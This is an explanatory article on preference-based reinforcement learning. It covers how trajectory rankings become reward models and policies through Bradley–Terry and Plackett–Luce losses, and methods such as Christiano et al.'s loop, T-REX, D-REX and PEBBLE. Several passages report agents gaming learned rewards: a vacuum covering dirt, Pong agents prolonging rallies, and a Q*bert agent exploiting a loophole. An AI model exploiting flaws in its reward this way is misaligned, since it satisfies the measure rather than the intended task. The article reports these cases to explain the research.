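# Preference-based reinforcement learning from trajectory rankings, and what it can specify

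## What is preference-based reinforcement learning, and why rank behaviour?

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act from people's judgements that one stretch of behaviour is better than another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to make the total as large as possible. Someone has to supply the rule that produces those rewards, whereas in the preference-based variant people supply comparisons instead. Robotics researchers took up the idea around 2011 for tasks they could neither write down as a formula nor demonstrate, and developers now use a closely related method to train chatbots.

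### A robot that has to walk

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* is a standard test problem in which a flat, two-legged figure in a physics simulator has to walk to the right. At each step, the agent controlling the figure receives the *state* of its body, 17 numbers that give the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the joints and the speeds at which all of these change. The agent responds with an *action*, which consists of six torques between −1 and 1, one for each hinge. The simulator then computes the next state, 0.008 seconds later. The agent's *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

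An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, unless the walker falls first. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory. For example, two seconds of walking is a segment of 250 steps.

Nothing in this description favours walking over lying down. That is the work of the *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step. For the walker it is:

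reward = 1 while the torso stays within set limits of height and tilt + forward speed in metres per second − 0.001 × the sum of the squared torques

The *return* is the total reward over a trajectory. Many algorithms *discount* later rewards by multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The return is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (0.8 seconds, for the walker) counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The agent tries different actions, and the learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the expected return. A policy with the highest possible expected return is optimal.

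Mathematicians call this arrangement a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The preference-based version changes only the reward. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) replaces it with a set of comparisons between trajectories and an unknown probability that a person will prefer one given trajectory to another. It uses a probability because people make mistakes.

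### The trouble with writing a reward, and with showing the movement

What the walker learns can depend heavily on the constants in its reward. A walker that keeps up 2 metres per second for a whole episode earns about 3,000. One that stands still earns 1,000, and one that lunges forward at 4 metres per second and falls after 100 steps earns about 500. If the bonus for staying upright is cut from 1 to 0.1, standing still earns only 100, while the lunge still earns about 410. Walking remains the best of the three, but an agent that has not yet discovered walking may well learn to lunge and fall. The torque penalty does little to discourage a violent gait. Running all six motors at full power subtracts only 0.006 per step, which an extra six millimetres per second of speed would offset. A designer who cares how the walk looks will have to try one value after another. Mistakes in the code can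 also change the reward. Farama Foundation notes that earlier versions gave the upright bonus on every step, whether or not the walker was within its limits.

Wirth and colleagues trace the difficulty to four problems. First, an agent can collect reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera sees no dirt may simply cover the dirt up. Second, the reward usually has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and these two functions interfere with each other, as in the lunge example above. Third, some events, such as a patient's death, ought to carry an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms. Fourth, when several aims compete, the designer has to set the trade-off between them without knowing what it should be.

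*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of earlier work on cancer treatment that assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death. It also mentions football, where a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in. Anyone who follows the game can rank these events, but nobody can say what numerical reward each should have.

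An obvious alternative is to show the agent what to do. In imitation learning, the agent copies a demonstration; in inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm looks for a reward function under which the demonstration would be optimal. Both need a person who can perform the task with the agent's body. Driving the walker by hand would mean setting six torques 125 times a second, and Farama Foundation's simulated humanoid needs 17. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) considers swarms of small robots, for which demonstration is even harder. An expert can hardly act as one robot in a swarm, and usually does not know what that robot should do, since the goal concerns the swarm as a whole. Even where demonstration is possible, Wirth and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning cannot improve on what the expert showed, because the expert supplies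 all the trajectories and the algorithm gets no feedback on new ones.

To rank behaviour, an expert only has to judge which of two attempts comes closer to the goal. The agent produces the attempts itself, so they are always things its body can do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare video clips more easily than give them numerical scores in some domains, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

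Some comparisons are still hard. Akrour and colleagues observed that policies with random parameters mostly do nothing interesting and are hard to rank, so they had to choose the first two demonstrations with some care to start the process. Being able to recognise a good walk helps little until a policy produces something like walking. Nearly identical clips are also hard to compare.

### What exactly people compare

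A person can express a preference about the walker at several levels. An *action preference* compares actions in a single state. For example, the person might prefer one set of torques to another when the left foot is about to land. This is convenient for the learning algorithm, which only has to pick the preferred action in every state, but it is hard for the person to judge because the right answer depends on everything that happens afterwards. A *state preference* is a judgement that one position of the body is better than another. Wirth and colleagues note that if this judgement concerns only the moment itself, it leaves unclear whether one visit to an excellent state is worth more than many visits to a fairly good one.

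Chess annotators judge moves and positions separately. They mark single moves from "??" (blunder) to "!!" (excellent) and use other symbols to show who stands better in a position. The two judgements can differ because, as Fürnkranz and colleagues remark, a very good move may be the only one that averts immediate defeat and still leave the player in a bad position.

A *trajectory preference* compares two whole courses of behaviour, and most of the literature uses this form. A person watches both and judges which had the better result. The algorithm then has to work out which of the many steps made the difference (the credit assignment problem). Trajectory preferences are the most general form, since an action preference is a preference between two trajectories that are one step long.

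If one walker begins upright and the other half-fallen, the person may prefer the first clip because of its lucky start and not because of its policy. Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could cope with different starting states. Christiano and colleagues, whose segments generally began in different states, acknowledged that this makes the comparisons harder to interpret but reported that their method worked anyway. Any single comparison of this kind is still ambiguous, despite the good results on their tasks.

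Numerical ratings contain more information than rankings. A ranking of two walks shows only which one a person prefers, while scores of 7 and 4 out of 10 also show by how much. Wirth and colleagues leave open whether people can supply this extra information reliably. They cite one experiment in which a mixture of ratings and comparisons did better than either alone, and they ask for more tests with human subjects. A demonstration can also be read as a preference for the expert's trajectory over all others, but only if we assume that the expert performed well.

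Rankings may also leave some pairs of trajectories unordered. Returns are numbers, so under them any two trajectories are either ordered or tied. A person comparing a fast, stumbling walk with a slow, smooth one may be unable to say which is better, which is different from judging them equally good. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore built their framework on a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. Most later methods assume a numerical score behind the judgements, so they cannot represent two trajectories as incomparable.

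### From swarm robots to language models

Later methods have kept the basic loop that Akrour and colleagues proposed in 2011. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, an algorithm fits a score to the rankings, and the robot searches for a policy with a higher score to demonstrate next. Akrour and colleagues had no simulator and no measurements such as the distance to a target, so they grouped the robot's raw sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each trajectory by the share of time it spent in each cluster. The score was a weighted sum of those shares. They tested the loop on a robot in a maze and on a pair of robots that had to coordinate. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a rule for choosing which policy to show next, and reported competent policies after about two dozen rankings on two small simulated problems, a car that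 must get up a hill and a model of cancer treatment.

The formal framework of Fürnkranz and colleagues dates from the same period. It starts from preferences over trajectories and uses them to derive preferences over policies, states and actions. Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, shortened what the expert has to watch to two brief runs from the same starting state. The runs were ten steps long in most tasks and lasted a few seconds in a bicycle simulator. The "expert" was a program that already contained a good policy and preferred whichever run resembled it more, so the experiments tested the algorithm but not how well people would answer such queries.

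In 2017, Wirth and colleagues sorted the existing methods by what the algorithm learns from the comparisons: a policy, a model that predicts preferences, or a numerical utility function from which a policy is derived. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks for both the reward and the policy, with paid contractors as judges. They worked with Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, whereas earlier work had relied on hand-made features and bodies with few moving parts. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) treats this work as the point when the field moved from whole trajectories and linear scores to segments and deep networks.

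Most readers will have met the idea through chatbots, under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In the usual form, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This is the one-step case of the problem above, in which the prompt is the state, the complete answer is the action, and the episode ends there. Both answers start from the same state, and the person sees the entire "trajectory". A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so one can also count each piece as an action, but each action then only adds text to the state, whereas the walker has momentum and can fall over.

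Text can have a multi-step structure too. In some of the summarisation systems that Abdelkareem and colleagues review, the state is the summary so far and an action adds one more sentence from the source document. A conversation of several turns is a clearer case, since what the user says next depends on what the model said before. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses such multi-turn interactions as a motivating example for learning from comparisons of whole trajectories. It contrasts preference-based reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the latter relies on a learned reward model that can be wrong and open to exploitation. The survey uses "preference-based" in an older, wider sense that covers methods with or without a fitted reward.

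### Ranking, reward and policy

When an algorithm fits a reward, the person's wishes, the reward and the agent's behaviour can differ, even if the person ranks sensibly, the reward fits the rankings and the policy does well by the reward. Suppose someone ranks clips of the walker by how steadily it walks, and in the steadier clips it also happens to hold its torso higher. A reward for torso height will predict every comparison correctly, but an agent that maximises this reward may stand as tall as it can and not walk at all.

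The reward may also be exactly right while the learning algorithm fails to find a policy that earns much of it, so that the walker still falls. Or the person's judgements may fit no reward function, because of the gaps described above or because the person cares about something that no sum of step-by-step numbers can express. Finding the fault requires separate checks of the reward and the policy. Experimenters can use fresh comparisons to test whether the reward predicts the ranking. They can test the policy by measuring its true return in a benchmark whose true reward they know and hide from the agent. Otherwise, somebody has to watch what the agent does and judge it against the original aim. Christiano and colleagues tested policies in both ways.

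Wirth and colleagues hold that the fitted reward doesn't have to match the person's own criterion, as long as it leads to the same optimal policy. They prefer to call it a "utility", partly for this reason. By this standard, a reward can succeed for the walker in its simulator without correctly explaining why anyone liked the walk.

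## How do rankings become a reward function and then a policy?

Most methods turn rankings into behaviour in two stages. An algorithm first fits a reward function to the person's choices, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward. The first stage has to solve the credit assignment problem, since people choose between whole clips.

### From a choice between two clips to a reward for each step

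The link is nearly always the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, predicts a reward for every step of both clips. Adding these up gives the clips their predicted returns, R₁ and R₂. The chance that the person prefers the first clip is then

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

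The predicted chance that the person prefers one clip to another depends only on the difference between their returns. Equal returns give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. The returns are not discounted, which assumes that the person doesn't mind when in the clip something happens.

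To fit the reward model, the algorithm computes a *cross-entropy loss* for each comparison:

loss = −μ₁ ln P(1 ≻ 2) − μ₂ ln P(2 ≻ 1)

If the person picks the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they pick the second, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1. For a tie, both are ½. Training adjusts the network to lower the total loss over all comparisons.

Suppose two clips of the walker last five steps each, though real clips are longer. The reward model predicts 0.3 for each step of the first and 0.1 for each step of the second, so the returns are 1.5 and 0.5, and the first clip has a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person prefers the first clip and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they prefer the second.

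The slope of the loss determines how far the predictions move. It equals the probability that the model gave to the answer the person did *not* choose, which is 0.27 if they agree with the model and 0.73 if they disagree. In a simplified case where each step's reward is a separate number and the learning rate is 0.1, agreement raises the reward of every step in the first clip by 0.027 and lowers the reward of every step in the second by the same amount, and the prediction goes from 73% to 78%. Disagreement moves each reward by 0.073 in the opposite direction, and the prediction falls to 57%.

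Every step in a clip gets the same correction because the return is a sum of the steps' rewards. If the walker lost the comparison because it stumbled at step four, the predicted reward for each of the four good steps falls as much as the reward for the stumble. Only further comparisons can separate the stumble from the good steps. Smooth strides appear in both winning and losing clips, so their corrections largely cancel, while stumbles appear mostly in losing clips, so their predicted reward keeps falling. A neural network speeds this up because similar states share its weights, so correcting one stumble also lowers the predicted reward for others. No number of comparisons can separate stumbles from something that always accompanies them, as with the torso height that went with steady walking.

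The curve is a modelling choice. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) describes both the logistic model and the older Thurstone model, which uses the normal distribution instead. With a noise parameter of 1, the Thurstone model turns the same lead of 1 into an 84% chance.

### Ranking three or more clips

A person may also put several clips in order at once. The *Plackett–Luce model* treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person takes the best clip out of the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

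P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ K) = the product, for k = 1 to K, of exp(R_k) / (exp(R_k) + exp(R_{k+1}) + … + exp(R_K))

If three clips have predicted returns of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of e² / (e² + e + 1) = 0.67 of ranking top. The second then has a probability of e / (e + 1) = 0.73 of beating the third. The order 2, 1, 0 therefore has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the reverse order. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability, here 0.72. With two clips, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. If the person names only the best clip, the probability of that choice is just the first factor. *Follow the Winners* (2026) derives this by adding up the probabilities of all rankings with the same winner.

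The alternative is to split the ranking into three pairs and treat each as a separate Bradley–Terry comparison. The pairs have probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, which multiply to 0.47. This isn't quite the probability of a ranking, because three independent comparisons can also form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no ranking can contain. With these returns, such cycles have a total probability of about 13%. In practice the two losses push the rewards in much the same direction. Plackett–Luce raises the top clip's return with a slope of 0.33 and lowers the bottom clip's with a slope of 0.36, compared with 0.39 for both when the ranking is split. Both losses leave the middle clip's return almost unchanged.

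Plackett–Luce also assumes *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the odds between two clips don't depend on what else is in the set. This keeps pairwise preferences consistent across sets, but it can give wrong predictions when clips are similar. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose a clip of walking or a clip of hopping. If we add a second, nearly identical clip of hopping, the model predicts that the person will rank walking first only a third of the time, although they would presumably still do so about half the time. Clips from a single policy are often nearly identical.

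*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports mixed evidence from earlier work on whether to fit rankings whole or split them into pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) showed that, in theory, fitting whole rankings makes better use of a large amount of data. A later comparison by Lee, Yi and Oh found that splitting the same rankings into pairs took less computation and gave better results in practice.

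Katkuri and colleagues ran their own test with a simulated robot arm. Instead of a person, a vision-language model (a language model that can also read images) ranked three, four or five still frames by how far the task had progressed. On each of three tasks, Plackett–Luce matched or beat the other preference-based methods with at least one ranking size, and its best configuration reached a mean success rate of 86%. However, Plackett–Luce was tested with three ranking sizes and the ordinary pairwise methods with only one. In two of the three tasks, either Plackett–Luce or the split version of the same rankings had the highest mean success rate, so the gain may come more from longer rankings than from the formula.

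### Training the reward and the policy together

A reward model is only reliable for behaviour that resembles the clips people compared. At the start of training, those clips show a policy that can do almost nothing. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept asking for comparisons while the agent learned. Their 2017 loop has five parts:

1. The current policy acts, and the program stores its trajectories.
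2. The program cuts short segments from these and selects pairs to show.
3. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. The program discards pairs the person could not compare.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on the predicted rewards, and the loop starts again.

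The parts run at the same time, so the policy keeps training while people answer. Their answers affect the policy only through the reward model.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes several changes to the basic recipe. The first is to train an *ensemble*, usually of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. The agent receives the average of their predictions, so one model's mistake has less influence, and the program uses disagreement among the models to select the pairs for step 2. The program also holds back part of the data from each model to check that it isn't just memorising answers.

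The second change allows for careless answers. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap between two clips grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is easy. The program therefore treats 10% of answers as random, split evenly between the two clips. A prediction of 73% becomes 0.9 × 73% + 5% = 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%. This caps the loss from a wrong answer at about 3. Without the adjustment, a wrong answer to a pair with a predicted lead of 10 would produce a loss of 10.

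The rewards also need a fixed level and scale. Adding 5 to the reward for every step raises the returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing the clips cannot determine whether the 5 should be included. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero and gave them a constant spread so that settings from ordinary reinforcement learning would still work. The level would matter if the agent could end an episode early, because a bonus on every step would reward it for surviving. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks, partly because ending an episode when the robot falls already reveals something about the goal.

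Refitting the reward model can change the reward for the same step from 0.4 to −0.2, so any estimate of future return that the agent built on the old reward is then wrong. The policy may also have settled on one way of moving and stopped trying others, so it fails to discover which actions earn more under the new reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose *policy gradient* methods, which use fresh trajectories to estimate how a small change to the policy would alter the return, then discard them. On the robot tasks they also increased a bonus for varied actions. In the Atari games they trained the reward model on 500 comparisons of random play before the policy started to learn, because the agent might otherwise pick up bad habits from an untrained reward model and never lose them.

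The loop nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 human comparisons per task. Results were more uneven on seven Atari games. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. On the robot tasks, training on a larger set of answers from a program that knew the true reward gave slightly better policies than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this happens because reward spreads over a clip, so actions that usually lead up to something good are also rewarded and the agent gets guidance earlier.

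"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested having people answer questions only at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the task, and the agent exploited what it missed. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never to score, which produced endless rallies. The paper concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent learns.

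### Learning from a fixed set of ranked demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), which uses rankings collected before training so that nobody has to be available throughout it. T-REX starts with a dozen or so recordings of mediocre performances, ordered from worst to best. It fits a reward model to this ranking with the Bradley–Terry loss, freezes the model, and trains a policy on the reward it predicts. The reward depends only on the states, so the recordings need not include the actions.

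Twelve recordings yield only 66 pairs, too few to train a neural network. T-REX therefore cuts thousands of short pieces out of the recordings and gives each piece the rank of the recording it came from. Many of these labels are wrong, since a poor game can contain a good moment. In most of the Atari games, T-REX pairs two pieces only if the one from the better recording starts no earlier than the one from the worse recording. This avoids comparing the opening of a good game with the later stages of a bad one, but it builds in the assumption that later stages deserve more reward.

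T-REX can beat its best demonstration because it learns a reward from whatever distinguishes good demonstrations from bad ones. Suppose a walker's demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, move at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres per second. A reward that rises with speed explains this ranking, and it scores a walker moving at 3 metres per second above all of them. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning only requires the demonstrations to be close to optimal under the reward, so it tends to reproduce their faults. A reward of zero everywhere would meet that requirement, but a single strict ranking rules it out. T-REX's extrapolation is still a guess, because nobody ranked a demonstration at 3 metres per second, and the person giving the rankings might find that speed dangerous.

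D-REX, the follow-up to T-REX introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), does not need a person to rank trajectories. It first trains a policy to copy unranked demonstrations. It then makes that policy worse by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones, and ranks the resulting trajectories from least to most noise. In the simulated robot tasks, it used 20 noise levels with five runs at each. D-REX then learns a reward and a policy from this ranking, as T-REX does. Features that become more common as noise increases get a low reward, and features that stay the same at every level have little effect on the reward.

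The table gives scores from five Atari games. The two methods started from different demonstrations, and each learned policy's score is the average from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would have scored lower.

| Game | T-REX: best demonstration | T-REX: learned policy | D-REX: best demonstration | D-REX: learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
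| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks, two of which involved simulated robots. These results stood out in 2019 because methods that copied the same demonstrations usually did no better than the demonstrator.

A high score doesn't always mean that the reward extrapolated well. T-REX's learned reward for Q*bert matched the true score poorly. The agent had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. D-REX exploited a known loophole in the same game. In Pong, the reward from T-REX favoured long games with no clear winner, much like the endless rallies of 2017. To check that its agent had learned more than a bonus for staying alive, D-REX compares it with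 an agent trained on a reward of 1 per step. The D-REX agent did better in every game except Pong.

Most of the T-REX experiments also used rankings from the games' true scores. When paid workers ranked the recordings by watching them, between 63% and 88% of their pairwise judgements were correct, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

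The D-REX paper gives a condition under which a policy is certain to beat the demonstrator, for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The demonstrator must fall short of the best possible return by more than

(the largest difference between the optimal and the learned policy in the total of any feature) + 2ε / (1 − γ)

where ε is the largest error of the learned reward in any state and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the second term is 200ε, so an error of up to 0.01 per state costs 2 units of return. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the highest possible return is 100. Improvement is therefore easiest to guarantee for a poor demonstrator and an accurate reward. Checking the condition would require the true reward, however, and its first term already demands that the learned policy behave much like the optimal one. It helps to explain the results but cannot predict in advance whether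 a given set of demonstrations will do.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) starts from the weaknesses of T-REX and D-REX. It points out that added noise may not make a policy steadily worse in more complex tasks, in which case D-REX's rankings would be wrong. It also notes that both methods optimise a frozen reward, so the agent may wander into states that no demonstration contained. New comparisons protected the 2017 agents against this.

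### Reusing old experience

The 2017 loop also wasted experience, because it discarded each batch after using it. *Off-policy* algorithms keep past steps in a store, the *replay buffer*, and learn from them many times. They need less new experience, but they work poorly when the reward changes. Soft actor-critic, a typical example, uses the stored rewards to train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that follows each action. If the buffer holds a reward of 0.4 for a lunge recorded an hour ago and −0.2 for the same lunge recorded after the latest refit of the reward model, the critic learns a value in between.

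*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) recalculates the reward of every step in the buffer whenever the reward model changes, so the stored rewards no longer contradict each other. The reward model needs only the states and actions already in the buffer, so this takes no extra human time. The critic still has to adjust to the new rewards.

Before the first question, PEBBLE lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps without any human feedback. The agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

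exploration reward = ln(distance from this state to its k-th nearest neighbour in the buffer)

A walker trained this way will have tried many postures and movements, so the person's first comparisons are between more than random twitches. PEBBLE later relabels this early experience with the learned reward, so it can still be used for training.

After this, the program collects a batch of comparisons, refits the reward model, relabels the buffer, trains the policy for a while and repeats. With 1,400 comparisons on simulated running and walking tasks, PEBBLE matched the performance of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. A modernised version of the 2017 method did not match its own underlying algorithm trained on the true reward, even with more comparisons. On a four-legged walking task, relabelling alone improved performance a lot, and adding the exploration phase improved it further.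 In all of these tests, a separate program made the comparisons according to the true reward. In other demonstrations, Lee and colleagues made the comparisons themselves, and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 of them.

Abdelkareem and colleagues regard the amount of computation that relabelling requires as PEBBLE's main limitation, but researchers still use its general design. In 2026, Katkuri and colleagues began their experiments with the same kind of exploration phase and trained the policy with soft actor-critic.

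### Doing without the reward model

Every method so far trains the policy on a learned reward model, so errors in that model pass to the policy. An algorithm can instead use the comparisons to adjust the policy directly. The early Bayesian method of Wilson and colleagues did this by measuring how close each trajectory was to what a candidate policy would do. Abdelkareem and colleagues note that measuring closeness by ordinary distance works well only when a few numbers are enough to describe the state.

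Newer methods use probabilities. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, score a trajectory by its likelihood under the policy, π(τ), which is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to each action in it. The chance that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ is then

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = π(τ₁)^α / (π(τ₁)^α + π(τ₂)^α)

where α sets how strongly the likelihoods affect the prediction. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in one short clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in another clip 0.5 and 0.2. Their likelihoods are 0.20 and 0.10. With α = 1, the first clip has a 67% chance of being preferred, and with α = 2 it has an 80% chance. Training lowers minus the logarithm of this probability, as before, and thus makes the actions in preferred clips more likely and those in rejected clips less likely.

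This is the Bradley–Terry formula with α ln π(τ) in place of the return, so each action's log-probability serves as a reward. *Direct preference optimisation*, a common way to train chatbots, has the same form but uses the change in each answer's likelihood relative to the original model, which discourages the new model from straying too far. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) extends a similar loss to rankings through Plackett–Luce, but assumes people are judging something different.

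Training the policy directly on the comparisons with a likelihood loss is simpler, because there is one fewer network to train and no separate reward for the policy to exploit. But without a reward model, there is no way to score new behaviour. In the 2017 experiments, people saw less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest. A policy trained with the likelihood loss alone learns only from the clips that people compared. A reward model can also be used to train a second agent from scratch, perhaps one with different motors, whereas a policy's action probabilities are specific to the body it was trained on.

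Luck also causes problems. Suppose a gust of wind carries a walker forward and the person prefers that clip. A reward model can give credit for being further forward, and the agent then learns which actions usually get it there. A loss based on the trajectory's likelihood includes only the agent's actions, so it makes the actions in that clip more likely even though the wind moved the walker. More comparisons will average this out, but they take more human time.

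The loss can also make a policy too rigid, because when all the comparisons agree, widening the gap between preferred and rejected actions always lowers the loss, and the policy may become nearly certain of a single action. Khorasani and colleagues report this problem for direct preference optimisation and argue that their own method, the Dual-Feedback Actor, keeps the varied actions of soft actor-critic. The optimal policy in soft actor-critic chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the expected return after that action, including a bonus for varied behaviour, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The difference between two actions' log-probabilities is therefore the difference between their Q values, divided by λ. If people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on Q, fitting a policy to those choices recovers the optimal one. The main proof covers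 choices between two actions in the same state, for problems small enough to list every state in a table.

Experiments with the Dual-Feedback Actor leave it fairly unclear how well the method would learn from human rankings. It matched or beat soft actor-critic on six control tasks, but it generated its own preferences from Q values estimated from the true rewards. The experiments tested learning from preferences alone only in a small grid world with random transitions, where the method beat approaches that fit a reward model and came close to a learner that knew the true reward. Those preferences came from a Bradley–Terry simulation, so they fitted the method's assumptions better than people's answers might.

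Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, instead keep a learned reward and drop Bradley–Terry. They object that the model forces preferences to be consistent. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time, but people's choices don't always follow this pattern. They also cite evidence that Bradley–Terry rewards overfit to mistaken answers. Their method puts the winners from all the pairs in one set and the losers in another. A network learns compact descriptions that distinguish the two sets, and the agent earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the description of the winners.

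On fixed datasets of human comparisons, this method produced about equally good policies when the researchers reversed up to 20% of the answers, while some rival methods lost as much as 73% of their performance on particular datasets. At 40%, every method got worse. Splitting the pairs into winners and losers discards information, because a mediocre clip that beat a terrible one counts as a winner, and if it also lost to a good clip it ends up in both sets. Rajaram and colleagues kept an explicit reward partly because it works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm and a designer can add it to a reward already written for the task.

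## How many comparisons does it take, and who can supply them?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), teaching an agent one task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. The simulated robot tasks needed 700 comparisons, or at most an hour of work, and the Atari games needed 5,500. The paper estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing used to train the agent cost about $25. It concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring little benefit, since computing already cost almost as much as human labor.

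Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, disagreed, calling preference-based methods impractical because they need so many answers, even for fairly simple tasks. They want end users to be able to adjust the agents around them, and an hour of comparing clips is a lot to ask of such users.

### Clips, frames and scores

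The 2017 study tested its method by changing one part at a time. When it replaced clips with single frames on the robot tasks, the agents did much worse, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. A 1.5-second clip covers 15 to 60 steps, depending on the robot, so comparing two clips corrects the predicted reward for that many steps in each, while comparing two frames corrects it for only one step in each.

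Longer clips helped more per comparison but less per frame. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, however long the clips are, so each extra step makes it harder to find out which step mattered. The best length therefore depends on how long people take to answer. The contractors needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, but with longer clips, their response time grew roughly linearly with clip length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which this linear growth had begun. Shorter clips would save hardly any time and provide less information, while longer ones would take more time to judge and still yield only one answer. In the Atari games, longer clips were also often easier to judge because they gave more context.

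The 2017 study asked people to compare short clips instead of whole trajectories, which let it collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier experiments of Akrour and colleagues in less than ten times the human time.

In another test, the reward model learned to predict the exact total reward of each clip, supplied by a program, instead of learning from comparisons. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, although exact totals contain more information. The paper's explanation is that rewards vary widely in size and so are hard to fit, whereas a comparison only requires the model to get the order right. In the Atari games, where the program reduced every reward to its sign, neither method was consistently better. The scores contained no human error, so the advantage of comparisons on the robot tasks came from easier fitting, not from people finding clips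 easier to compare than to score.

### Choosing which pairs to show

An agent produces far more clips than anyone can compare. For each pair it showed, the 2017 program drew ten candidate pairs, had each of its three reward models predict which clip would be preferred, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose the three models give the first clip a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of being preferred. Either answer will be strong evidence against one of them. If all three give it 50%, they agree that the clips are about equally good, and the answer will be close to random.

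*Information gain* makes this precise. It is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the separate predictions:

information gain = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Both pairs have an average prediction of 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. For the pair on which the models disagree, the separate predictions have 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, or 0.65 on average, so an answer is worth about 0.35 bits. For the other pair it is worth nothing.

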